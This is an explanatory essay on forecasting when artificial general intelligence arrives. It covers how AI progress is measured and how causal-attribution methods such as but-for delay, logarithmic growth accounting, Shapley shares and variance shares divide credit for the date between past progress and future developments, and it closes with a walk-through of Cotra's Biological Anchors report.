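# How much past progress and future developments determine when AGI arrives

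## What the forecasts are about and what drives AI progress

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a skilled human. A timeline forecast gives a probability distribution over the year in which AGI, or a related milestone, first arrives. Every such forecast depends both on what already exists (computing power, data, algorithms, trained researchers) and on what has not happened yet (new chips, new ideas, AI systems that do research, deliberate delay). Readers cannot tell from the date alone how much a forecast depends on each.

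A reader who knows only the year a forecaster predicts for AGI cannot tell which news should change the forecast. Suppose two forecasters both predict AGI in 2032. The first thinks that existing methods are good enough, and that AGI needs only the larger training runs that planned data centres will make possible. The second thinks that today's methods lack something essential, expects somebody to discover it around 2030, and allows two years to turn the discovery into a working system. If investors cancel half of the data centres, the first forecaster has to push the date back, while the second may hardly need to change it. If nobody has made the discovery by 2031, that gives only the second forecaster a reason to doubt the date.

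### What counts as AGI

Forecasters also mean different things by AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, collects the definitions now in use. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as human-level performance on "most economically valuable work". Surveys of AI researchers use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for machines that outperform humans at every task. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has used a definition that compares AI with the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted psychologists' test batteries to score AI against a well-educated adult in ten cognitive domains. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and long-term memory was among the largest gaps.

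These definitions differ in how much they require. A system could meet OpenAI's by doing most paid work, even if the best mathematicians and lawyers still comfortably outperformed it. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, but the median for full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later. The forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, was about 2033 in early 2026, but its criteria are less demanding than many definitions. The 2033 and 2047 forecasts therefore concern different milestones and were made at different times, so the gap between them doesn't necessarily reflect a difference in optimism.

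Sarma and colleagues point out that a capability can exist inside one company well before people use it widely, and that wide use can come well before measurable effects on productivity or employment. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. Here, AGI's arrival date means the date when the capability first exists.

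### What goes into AI progress

Four inputs drive most AI progress. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Data is the text, code, images and, increasingly, AI-generated material that the model learns from. Algorithms are the methods, from the network's architecture to its training recipe. Research labour is the work of finding those methods, done by people and, as Davidson (2026) stresses in *Updates from METR report*, now also by AI systems working alongside them.

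The inputs depend on one another. Researchers find better algorithms largely by running experiments, which use compute, and more compute is of limited use without enough good data to train on. Forecasters still need a way to add up progress from these different sources. They usually start with algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given performance. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of what might follow AGI, illustrates this with AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. The compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy has fallen roughly threefold each year. At that rate, a result that took 81 units of compute takes one unit four years later.

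Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a developer trained last year's model with 10^26 FLOP and trains this year's with 4 × 10^26 FLOP, using methods that are three times as efficient. Effective compute has then grown by a factor of 4 × 3 = 12, so matching the new model's performance with last year's methods would take 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP.

Those figures are close to the real ones. Genewein and colleagues report that compute for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade. They rely on an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, which puts the growth at four- to fivefold a year. Two older trends account for most of this growth. Compute per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, and investment in hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Multiplied together, they give 3.75-fold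 growth a year, close to the observed rate. Published estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency range from about threefold to about sixfold a year, and researchers dispute both the rate and what it measures.

Genewein and colleagues multiply 1.5 × 2.5 × 3, get 11.25, and round it down to tenfold growth a year as a cautious estimate. Using the top of each range instead, fivefold for training compute and sixfold for algorithms, would give thirtyfold growth a year. Over five years, tenfold annual growth would multiply effective compute by 100,000, while thirtyfold growth would multiply it by about 24 million.

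Effective compute treats better algorithms and more chips as interchangeable, which is true only when either could deliver the same performance. This weakness matters for the two forecasters because, if AGI needs an idea that no amount of compute can replace, effective compute can grow for decades without anyone reaching AGI.

The formula also leaves out some current progress. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report* that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, including letting it use more computing power while it works out an answer. They report that initial training still brings improvements too. However, a count of training FLOP does not include the FLOP a model uses to answer.

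### Three ways to measure what comes out

Growth in the inputs matters to a forecast only through its effect on what AI can do. Forecasters mostly track AI's capabilities with three measures, each of which fails to capture something different.

Time horizon, the measure most people have seen on a chart, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates it by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, mainly in software, and having models attempt the same tasks. The best models' horizons rose from about an hour in March 2025 to up to 27 hours in November 2026, though the later figure comes from a newer and harder set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that horizons now double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold a year. In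 January 2026, METR had put the doubling time at about 196 days over the whole record and 131 days since 2023, or about 3.6-fold and sevenfold growth a year (METR, 2026).

The slope of METR's time horizon trend looks robust, but the horizons themselves are less certain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in the human times as large as the ordinary spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

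Equal steps on the chart may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold steps. A constant doubling time can therefore represent quite different amounts of progress in different years.

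Time horizons also depend on the kind of task. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's tasks are well defined and have checkable answers, unlike most jobs. So although a 27-hour horizon is good evidence of fast progress, it is poor evidence that a model can replace someone for three working days.

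The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is broader, combining results from many benchmarks into a single score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. The first reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, came out in September 2024. Since then, according to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without that ability. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers can train models directly on tasks in these fields because a computer can check the answers. AGI would have to do virtually any cognitive task, so the speed-up in these two fields may overstate how fast it is approaching.

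The third measure, pretraining loss, applies to an earlier stage. It measures how well a base model, before any further training, predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and a lower loss is better. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If a model gave the right token a probability of 0.5 in one place and 0.25 in another, the losses are 0.69 and 1.39, which average to 1.04. Pretraining loss is also called log-perplexity.

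OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed pretraining loss as a metric that developers could share in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), and published OpenAI's record for 13 models. The models were tested on code from OpenAI's codebase that the company had kept out of training. From 2022 through 2025, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since early 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast, as Cotra and Denain calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). This means that the typical (geometric mean) probability a model gives to the correct next token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

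That is a striking change, but the same record shows how much progress the measure can miss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models are nearly three years apart and score 126 and 153 on the ECI. Nearly all of that progress must have come from later stages of training and from reasoning. Mowshowitz adds that loss is hard to compare between model families because they split text into tokens differently, and that OpenAI concedes its test set is small. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated the progress that loss misses, using reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with equally good base models, ECI scores still rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores did overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. It is unknown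 whether the closed models at the frontier behave the same way.

All three measures show that progress is fast and has recently sped up, at least in fields with checkable answers. But none has a known threshold for AGI. Nobody knows whether AGI would correspond to an ECI of 180 or 250, or whether any score on existing benchmarks would be enough.

### What has happened, what has not, and what nobody knows

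The arrival date of AGI depends on past progress, future developments, and how much effective compute AGI requires. Past progress has left a stock of chips, data, published methods and trained people. Future progress is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues think it plausible that progress up to 2030 slows because data or energy runs short, continues at its present pace, or accelerates sharply because AI systems speed up AI research. In models that assume AGI becomes possible at some threshold of effective compute, that threshold is already fixed, even though no one has measured it.

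The amount of compute AGI requires should be counted separately from future developments, even though people will only learn it later. Suppose AGI requires 1,000 times today's effective compute, and effective compute grows tenfold a year. Developers would reach AGI in three years. If new evidence puts the requirement at 1,000,000 times today's level, the forecast moves to six years, but only because the forecaster has learned something. Past progress and the pace of development are unchanged. If the requirement instead stays at 1,000 times today's level and growth falls to about 3.2 times a year, the forecast also moves to six years, but this time because AGI has been delayed by a slowdown that a funder or a government could have prevented.

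The two forecasters described at the beginning disagree first about whether existing methods can reach AGI with enough compute, which is a fixed fact. If a new discovery is needed, the year someone makes it is a future event. Evidence about one is not necessarily evidence about the other. For example, a run of disappointing results from larger models might persuade the first forecaster that a new idea is necessary without showing when someone will find it.

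Investment commitments belong partly to the past and partly to the future. AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, Bengio and colleagues note, and some of the compute of the next few years is already on order or under construction. That compute will exist unless somebody intervenes. How far it counts as past progress depends on how hard it would be to stop. A company can easily drop a plan it has only announced, but abandoning a half-finished data centre whose chips are paid for is expensive. A late power connection can still delay a data centre at that stage.

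For the first forecaster, the answer depends largely on whether signed contracts count as past progress. If they do, the 2032 date already looks mostly settled, but if only the machines running today count, most of what determines it still lies ahead.

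## Ways to measure how much the past or the future determines the date

Forecasters who agree on where the past ends can still give different, correct answers about how much of the date it determines, because they may be measuring different things. Suppose, for illustration, that the largest training run used 10^18 FLOP in 2012 and uses 10^27 now, and that AGI becomes possible at 10^29. The past has then supplied 1% of the compute that the final training run needs, but 82% of the growth needed from 2012 onward, counted in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Forecasters already know how large today's training runs are, so their size adds nothing to the uncertainty about the date.

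Four measures cover most of what people mean by how much a factor determines the date of AGI. But-for delay is how much later AGI would arrive if one factor had been absent or smaller. Growth accounting divides growth among the inputs that produced it, usually in logarithms. A Shapley share is a factor's average contribution to a joint result across every order in which the factors could be added. The share of forecast variance is the fraction of a forecaster's uncertainty that learning the truth about one factor would be expected to remove.

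Some philosophers deny that the causes of a single event, such as the first arrival of AGI, can contribute to it to different degrees. Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026) disagree in *Degrees of Token Causality*. They draw on a large psychology literature to argue that people think about causes in degrees, and that these degrees give scientists useful information.

### But-for delay

The philosopher David Lewis described a cause as "something that makes a difference" from what would have happened without it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), Lewis's 1973 theory dealt with whether an event happens, and a later version also covered when and how it happens. The timing of the event is the important part for AGI timelines.

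Northcott (2008), in *Weighted Explanations in History*, turns this idea into a formula. The strength of a cause is the level of the effect with the cause, minus the level with some alternative in its place, while everything else stays the same. For a date, it is convenient to subtract the other way round:

but-for delay = T(C0, W) − T(C1, W)

Here T is the arrival date, C1 is the actual level of the factor, C0 is the alternative level, and W is everything else.

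Suppose AGI requires a training run of 10^29 FLOP, the largest run so far used 10^27, and the largest run grows fourfold a year from now on. AGI would then arrive in about 3.3 years. If developers had only reached 10^26 by now, it would arrive 1.7 years later. If they were still at the 2012 level of 10^18, it would arrive 15 years later. But if growth stopped today, nobody would ever reach 10^29. Removing the growth since 2012 therefore delays AGI by 15 years, while removing future growth delays it forever, so the two effects cannot be converted into percentages.

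The result depends heavily on the chosen alternative, and Northcott stresses that a cause has no single strength independent of that choice. It also depends on the comparison date. Northcott's example is the 2001 terrorist attacks on the United States. The cell that Mohammed Atta formed in Germany helps explain why they happened in 2001 rather than 2002. It does much less to explain why they happened in 2001 rather than after 2020, since Bin Laden's network would probably have had another cell ready by then. Similarly, if AGI arrives in 2032, a late power connection might explain why it did not arrive in 2031. Explaining why it did not arrive as late as 2070 would require looking back at decades of falling chip prices.

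But-for delay gives strange results when somebody else was about to do the same thing. In a standard philosophical example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, and Billy's flies through the empty space a moment later. Suzy broke the bottle, but without her throw it would have survived only a moment longer. *Shapley values* (Sempere 2019) makes the same point about calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented at roughly the same time. If either had not invented it, the other still would have, so each has a but-for effect close to zero.

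A discovery can be necessary for AGI even if whoever made it was replaceable. Suppose AGI is impossible without a certain network architecture, which one laboratory published in 2017 and a rival would otherwise have published in 2018. The architecture is then a necessary cause of AGI, but the laboratory is a replaceable one. Without the laboratory, AGI would arrive about a year later if all later work had to wait for the architecture, and hardly any later if the field would have caught up by now. People who call a breakthrough indispensable and people who call it inevitable may therefore both be right, since the first group means that AGI required the idea and the second means that someone else would have discovered it.

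Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of causation that still counts Suzy's throw as a cause. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2018) explains that, under this definition, A can be a cause of B if B would depend on A under some change in the circumstances. If Billy had not thrown, the shattering would have depended on Suzy's throw. Further conditions exclude Billy, whose rock never hit anything. The paper also defines a degree of responsibility, 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes needed before the outcome depends on the cause. Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2, because only one change is needed. When a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters have to switch sides before any one vote is decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6.

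By the same rule, a laboratory that found a method while two rivals were close behind would get a degree of 1/3. That may be a fairer measure of credit than zero, but it cannot be converted into months. The degrees also don't have to add up to 100%, and those of the eleven voters add up to 183%.

Measuring delay also includes causes that only change the date. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett imagined rain in December that postpones a forest fire from January to February. He thinks common sense would call the rain a cause of the delay but not of the fire. Similarly, hardly anyone would call a moratorium that moved AGI from 2031 to 2033 a cause of AGI, but its value in the formula is minus two years, because AGI would have come two years sooner without it.

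A measure based on whether AGI arrives can miss effects on when it arrives. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how much disease an exposure causes. *Causal models in epidemiology* gives the example of a workplace allergen that brings on asthma earlier in people who would have developed it eventually. The usual formulas cannot account for those cases. Similarly, if AGI is certain to exist by 2100 with or without some factor, removing that factor does not change the probability of AGI by 2100, even if it moves the date by twenty years.

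### Growth accounting in logarithms

Responsibility is easy to divide between causes whose effects add together. Sober (2010), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, asks whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. Physicists can work out each force separately and add the two. The inputs to AI progress multiply instead, so giving each an ordinary percentage share is misleading.

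In the earlier example, effective compute grew twelvefold in a year, fourfold from training compute and threefold from algorithms. It would have grown only threefold without the extra compute, which is 75% less, and only fourfold without the better algorithms, which is 67% less. The two percentages add up to 142%.

Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, get the same percentages from hypothetical cancer rates. The rate is 1 case per 100,000 person-years for people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 for drinkers, 4 for smokers and 12 for people who do both. Cases that need both causes count toward both percentages, and with more causes the sum of the percentages has no upper limit. They describe a dispute from the 1970s in which scientists at the US National Institutes of Health attributed as much as 40% of cancer to people's jobs. Critics replied that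 smoking, diet and alcohol together left much less than 40% to explain. This was a mistake because one case can have several causes. A forecaster would make the same mistake by arguing that algorithms can explain at most 25% of AI progress because compute explains 75%.

Logarithms solve this problem when the factors multiply, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Compute's share of the twelvefold growth is log 4 / log 12, or 56%, and algorithms' share is log 3 / log 12, or 44%.

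The approach comes from economics. In 1957 Robert Solow modelled a country's output as Q = A × K^α × L^(1−α), where K is capital, L is labour and A is the state of technology. In growth rates, this becomes:

growth of Q = growth of A + α × growth of K + (1 − α) × growth of L

Suppose output grows 3% a year, capital 4% and labour 1%, and α is 0.3. Capital then contributes 1.2 percentage points of the growth and labour 0.7. The remaining 1.1 points, known as the residual, count as technical progress. *Notes for Solow (1957)*, which are lecture notes, list two assumptions behind the method. The first is that each unit of an input is paid what the last unit adds to output, which is why economists can read α from capital's share of income. The second is constant returns to scale, which means that doubling both capital and labour doubles output.

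AI researchers do not need income shares, because they define algorithmic efficiency as a saving in compute. But they often estimate it as a residual too, from whatever improvement the growth in compute does not explain. The estimate for algorithms can therefore include the effects of better data or of mistakes in the compute figures.

The same arithmetic can separate past progress from future progress. From 10^18 to 10^29 FLOP is eleven orders of magnitude, and developers have covered nine of them, or 82%. The figure of 1% comes from dividing 10^27 by 10^29. It is the right figure for planning the final training run, which needs 100 times as much compute as today's largest, because developers still have to obtain nearly all of that capacity. The 82% is better for estimating how long this will take, provided compute keeps growing by a constant factor each year. The first nine orders of magnitude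 took 14 years, so at that pace the last two will take about three more, and 14 years is 82% of the total.

If growth slows to half as many orders of magnitude a year, the last two take about six years. The past still accounts for 82% of the orders of magnitude but only 69% of the time.

The logarithmic share also depends on where the count begins. Past progress covers three of five orders of magnitude, or 60%, if the count starts at 10^24 FLOP, but 27 of 29, or 93%, if it starts at a single operation. There is no natural starting point, so anyone who quotes such a figure should state the one they used.

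A larger share also doesn't make the past more necessary than the future. Northcott discusses the battle of Waterloo, assuming that neither the British nor the Prussians could have beaten Napoleon alone. On that assumption, both were equally important to the victory, even if the British had ten times as many soldiers. Similarly, AGI in the compute example requires both the nine orders of magnitude already covered and the last two.

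### Shapley share

Logarithms don't divide progress cleanly between factors when one factor makes another more effective. Suppose a new algorithm alone doubles performance and more compute alone multiplies it by 10, but the two together multiply it by 80. Without an interaction, they would multiply it by 20, so the additional factor of 4 requires both.

One way to divide the credit is to add the factors one at a time and see how much each contributes when it joins. But the result depends on the order:

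| Order | Algorithm | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm added first | ×2 (16%) | ×40 (84%) |
| Compute added first | ×8 (47%) | ×10 (53%) |
| Average of the two, in logarithms | ×4 (32%) | ×20 (68%) |

The last row gives the Shapley shares, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. The algorithm's share is the average of log 2 and log 8, divided by log 80. With more factors the principle is the same, and the general formula for factor i is:

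φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

There are n factors, and S is a group of factors already present. The term v(S) is the result with only those factors present, so the second bracket is what factor i adds when it joins them. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) applied this method to real image-recognition systems because its model of progress was nonlinear and gave no simpler way to split the credit. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used it to attribute most of the gains in language modeling to compute.

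Shapley's method has a strong mathematical justification because it is the only method that satisfies all four conditions listed in *Compositional RL* (2026), a paper on teams of language models. The conditions are that the shares add up to the total, interchangeable factors get equal credit, a factor that never changes anything gets none, and a factor's share when two problems are combined is the sum of its shares in each.

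Those conditions still leave open which units to use and how to divide the factors, and both choices affect the result. The algorithm's share of the same improvement is 32% in logarithms but 45% in ordinary units. Suppose also that compute consists of chips and electricity, and neither is any use without the other. Counting them as two factors instead of one lowers the algorithm's logarithmic share from 32% to 26%, although the technology hasn't changed.

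*Causal Attribution Bounds* (Weitze, 2025) argues that the ambiguity is unavoidable because no fact determines how to divide credit for a joint effect. Weitze proposes crediting each cause with the effect it has alone, allowing any division of the rest, and reporting the full range. In the example, the algorithm's share is between 16% and 47%. This range is wide, so the single figure of 32% depends heavily on the choice of method.

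This is why percentages for causes that are each necessary add up to 100 only if somebody chooses a rule for dividing them. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Lung cancer affected 0.12% of workers with neither risk factor, 0.95% of those who only smoked, 0.67% of those exposed only to asbestos, and 4.51% of those with both. For a worker with both, removing smoking would cut the risk by 85%, and removing asbestos would cut it by 79%. Luo and colleagues split responsibility equally wherever both factors play a part, and get 52% for smoking, 46% for asbestos and 3% for neither (rounded).

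Courts and advertisers have used other rules. Luo and colleagues note that in one asbestos case, the UK Supreme Court assigned full responsibility to exposure at work, although that exposure had raised the risk by only about 18%. Advertisers often give all the credit for a sale to the last advertisement a customer clicked. Crediting AGI entirely to the last breakthrough before it would apply the advertisers' rule. Weitze rejects that rule because it can give credit to something that had no effect.

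To calculate Shapley shares for the past and the future, we also have to estimate what future developments would achieve without the past. This is hard because the engineers of 2030 will design chips with tools that already exist, and researchers will test new algorithms on computers that companies have already built. Next year's algorithm may exist partly because of this year's chips. Weitze treats such indirect effects as joint, because the earlier cause started the process and the later one completed it. A range is therefore less misleading than a single share for the past or the future.

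Shapley shares can also mislead someone making a decision. Sempere favours them over but-for effects partly because of cases like this. Two donors can jointly fund a project worth 15, or each can fund a separate project worth 10. If each counts the whole 15 as their own, they choose the joint project and produce 15 instead of 20. With Shapley shares of 7.5 each, they would choose the separate projects. But if one donor has already paid for half of the joint project, the other can produce 15 by completing it or 10 by funding a separate project. A donor who still counted only 7.5 for the joint project would choose the separate one and produce less.

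Past investment in AI is like the payment already made. A government deciding whether to slow the growth of computing needs to know the but-for delay, which is how much later AGI would arrive if growth slowed from now on. A Shapley share is better suited to describing how a result came about. Weitze similarly recommends solving decision problems directly wherever possible and reserving attribution for communication.

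### Share of forecast variance

The remaining measure concerns what a forecaster does not know. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, is a typical distance from the mean in years. The law of total variance splits the variance of the arrival date T into two parts:

Var(T) = Var(E[T | X]) + E[Var(T | X)]

X is an unknown factor, and E stands for an average. The first part is how much the expected date varies with X. The second is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, after the forecaster learned X. Dividing the first part by the total gives X's share of the uncertainty.

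Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that existing methods can reach AGI. The forecaster expects AGI in 2032 if they can, with a standard deviation of 3 years, and in 2044 if they cannot, with a standard deviation of 9 years. The overall mean is 2038, and each expected date is 6 years away from it, so the variance between the two cases is 6² = 36. The average variance within each case is (3² + 9²)/2 = 45. The total variance is 81, and uncertainty about whether existing methods suffice accounts for 36/81, or 44%, of it.

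The answer to that question is already fixed, so 44% of the variance comes from something that neither past investment nor future policy can alter. The other 56% comes from everything else, including when somebody finds the missing idea, if there is one. These shares are averages over the possible answers, and the actual answer might reduce the uncertainty much less. The forecaster's overall standard deviation is 9 years. Learning that existing methods suffice would cut it to 3 years, but learning that they do not would leave it at 9.

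By this measure, anything everyone already knows has a share of zero, however much it contributed. Rothman and Greenland describe the same effect in chickens with yellow shanks (lower legs), a trait that requires both certain genes and a diet of yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the trait in only one and concludes that it is genetic. Another farmer, who keeps only the susceptible strain and feeds some birds white corn, concludes that it comes from diet. Both causes are necessary in both flocks, but each farmer notices only the one that varies. Forecasters who all know how much compute exists today will likewise argue about other things, even though AGI would be much further away without that compute.

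This also gives one way to decide whether signed contracts count as past progress. A forecaster can treat a planned data centre like one that is already running if it is almost certain to open on time, because it then adds almost nothing to the variance. It still adds uncertainty if its power connection is in doubt.

Variance shares depend on who is forecasting and when. A forecaster who is already certain that existing methods suffice would give the question of whether they suffice a share of zero, even if that forecaster is wrong. The method also fails for anyone who thinks AGI might never arrive, because the date then has no finite variance. They can instead divide their uncertainty about a yes-or-no question, such as whether AGI will arrive by 2040.

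The time left until AGI is roughly the remaining distance divided by the speed of progress, so doubling the speed saves one year if AGI is two years away and ten years if it is twenty years away. When both distance and speed are uncertain, some of the variance therefore comes from their interaction, and forecasters again need a convention to divide it between the two factors.

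## Forecasts that compare available computing power with an estimated requirement

Compute-based forecasts put numbers on both the distance to AGI and the speed of progress. The forecaster estimates how much effective compute AGI requires, compares that with the effective compute of today's largest training run, and works out how long growth will take to close the gap. If effective compute is E today and grows by g orders of magnitude a year, it will be E × 10^(g × t) after t years. Setting this equal to the requirement, R, and taking logarithms to base 10 gives:

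years to AGI = (log R − log E) / g

In the earlier example, AGI requires 1,000 times today's effective compute, and effective compute grows tenfold a year. The gap (log R − log E) is three orders of magnitude and g is 1, so the forecast is three years.

Past progress affects the forecast through E, the term forecasters know best because they can estimate the chips and training time behind existing models. Epoch AI, for example, lists Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data to use more than 10^26 FLOP. Future developments affect the forecast through g. The value of R is already fixed, but nobody knows what it is.

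The requirement R stays fixed only if the forecaster defines it using one year's methods, such as the compute AGI would need with 2020 algorithms. Better algorithms then count as growth in effective compute. A forecaster who also lowered R as algorithms improved would count the same progress twice.

### How far each term moves the date

With growth of one order of magnitude a year, the formula gives these waits for a near and a more distant AGI:

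| | Gap of 3 orders of magnitude | Gap of 6 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3 years | 6 years |
| One order of magnitude less past progress | 4 years (1 later) | 7 years (1 later) |
| Half as much growth each year from now on | 6 years (3 later) | 12 years (6 later) |

Losing an order of magnitude of past progress delays AGI by 1/g years however far away it is, because developers have to make up that ground at the current growth rate, g. Halving growth doubles the remaining wait, so the future rate matters more the further away AGI is. For someone who thinks that only half an order of magnitude remains, halving growth adds six months.

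The two effects also compound. If growth halves, each missing order of magnitude takes two years to close instead of one. With a gap of three orders of magnitude, the two changes together therefore delay AGI by five years, one year more than the sum of their separate delays.

Raising the requirement tenfold delays the forecast date as much as reducing past progress tenfold. But forecasters are much more likely to be badly wrong about the requirement. They might misjudge the largest existing training run by a factor of two or three, while serious estimates of the requirement have differed by more than ten orders of magnitude.

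The variance calculation shows how much this matters. If the forecaster's standard deviation is σ_R for the requirement (in orders of magnitude) and σ_g for growth, and the two are independent, then approximately:

variance of the date = (σ_R / g)² + (gap × σ_g / g²)²

Suppose the standard deviation is 2 orders of magnitude for the requirement and 20% for growth. With a gap of 3 orders of magnitude and g = 1, the requirement contributes 2² = 4 to the variance and growth contributes (3 × 0.2)² = 0.36. The requirement, which no future event determines, therefore accounts for 4/4.36, or about 92%, of the variance. With a gap of 6, growth contributes 1.44 and the requirement's share falls to 74%. With a gap of 10, the two contribute equally.

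This calculation slightly overstates the requirement's share. A standard deviation of 2 around a gap of 3 leaves a 7% chance that developers have already passed the requirement. Because AGI does not exist, the model has to exclude those cases, which lowers the share to about 88%.

### The Biological Anchors report

The best-known forecast of this kind is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate when transformative AI (TAI) would arrive. In Epoch AI's summary of the definition, a model is transformative if running many copies of it would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Unlike the definition of AGI used here, this one concerns a system's effects, although Cotra was picturing a model that could do almost everything remote workers can.

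Cotra began with the compute needed to train such a model using 2020 algorithms. The human brain served as a guide because it is the one known example of general intelligence. Cotra put the brain's processing at roughly 10^15 FLOP per second and supposed that a transformative model would need ten times as much. For most of the estimates, the training requirement was then:

training FLOP = F × H × D

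F is the compute the model uses per "subjective second", the time in which it processes as much data as a person does in one second. D is the number of data points it needs, which grows with the size of the model. H is the effective horizon length, roughly how much experience the model needs before anyone can tell whether a change to it has helped. This is about a second for predicting the next word but might be months for learning a difficult new skill. Cotra considered every value from one second to several years plausible, and called H the biggest source of uncertainty.

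For example, with F at 10^16, a horizon of 3 × 10^4 seconds (a little over eight hours) and 2 × 10^13 data points, training would take 6 × 10^33 FLOP. Cotra's full calculation, which used probability distributions instead of single values, gave about 3 × 10^34 FLOP for horizons of this kind.

The report combined six such "anchors". The medians below come from Epoch AI's summary and the weights from Cotra's report:

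| Anchor | Basis for the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A network slightly larger than the brain, with H up to 1,000 seconds | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | The same processing power, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | As for short horizon, with H from 1,000 to a million seconds | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
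| Long horizon | As for short horizon, with H from a million to a billion seconds | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | All computation in animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | (not estimated) | 10% |

Cotra calculated two of the anchors by multiplication, one for a human lifetime and one for evolution. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second for 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised this about a thousandfold, partly because AI models need far more data than children do, and partly because human inventions tend to take more resources to make than their natural counterparts. For evolution, Cotra multiplied 10^16 seconds by 10^21 animals alive at a time and 10^4 FLOP per second for each animal, to get 10^41 FLOP. The figure of 10^4 assumes that the average ancestor had about as much computing power as a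 nematode worm.

Cotra also used the fact that nobody had built TAI yet. The largest training run of 2019, for DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar, used about 10^23 FLOP. Cotra ruled out any requirement below that and gave less weight to requirements up to 10^27 FLOP, reasoning that companies would already have paid for a training run that could produce something so valuable. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's.

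The weighted average of the six medians is close to the medium-horizon figure, and their standard deviation is about three orders of magnitude, before counting the uncertainty within each anchor. This spread is wider than the 2 used in the variance formula above.

In the second half of the report, Cotra projected when somebody could afford the required compute. Cotra assumed that algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years and that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years. Spending on the largest training run would rise sharply until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Hardware and algorithmic progress would eventually level off. If the requirement exceeded the evolution anchor, TAI would not arrive this century. According to Epoch AI, the resulting forecast was a 10% chance of TAI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by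 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

The simple formula comes close to the same date. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, eleven orders of magnitude less than the medium-horizon anchor. Cotra's long-run trends multiply to growth of about 2.5-fold a year, or 0.39 orders of magnitude. Dividing 11 by 0.39 gives 28 years, which means 2048. (This leaves out the early jump in spending and the later slowdowns, which pull in opposite directions.)

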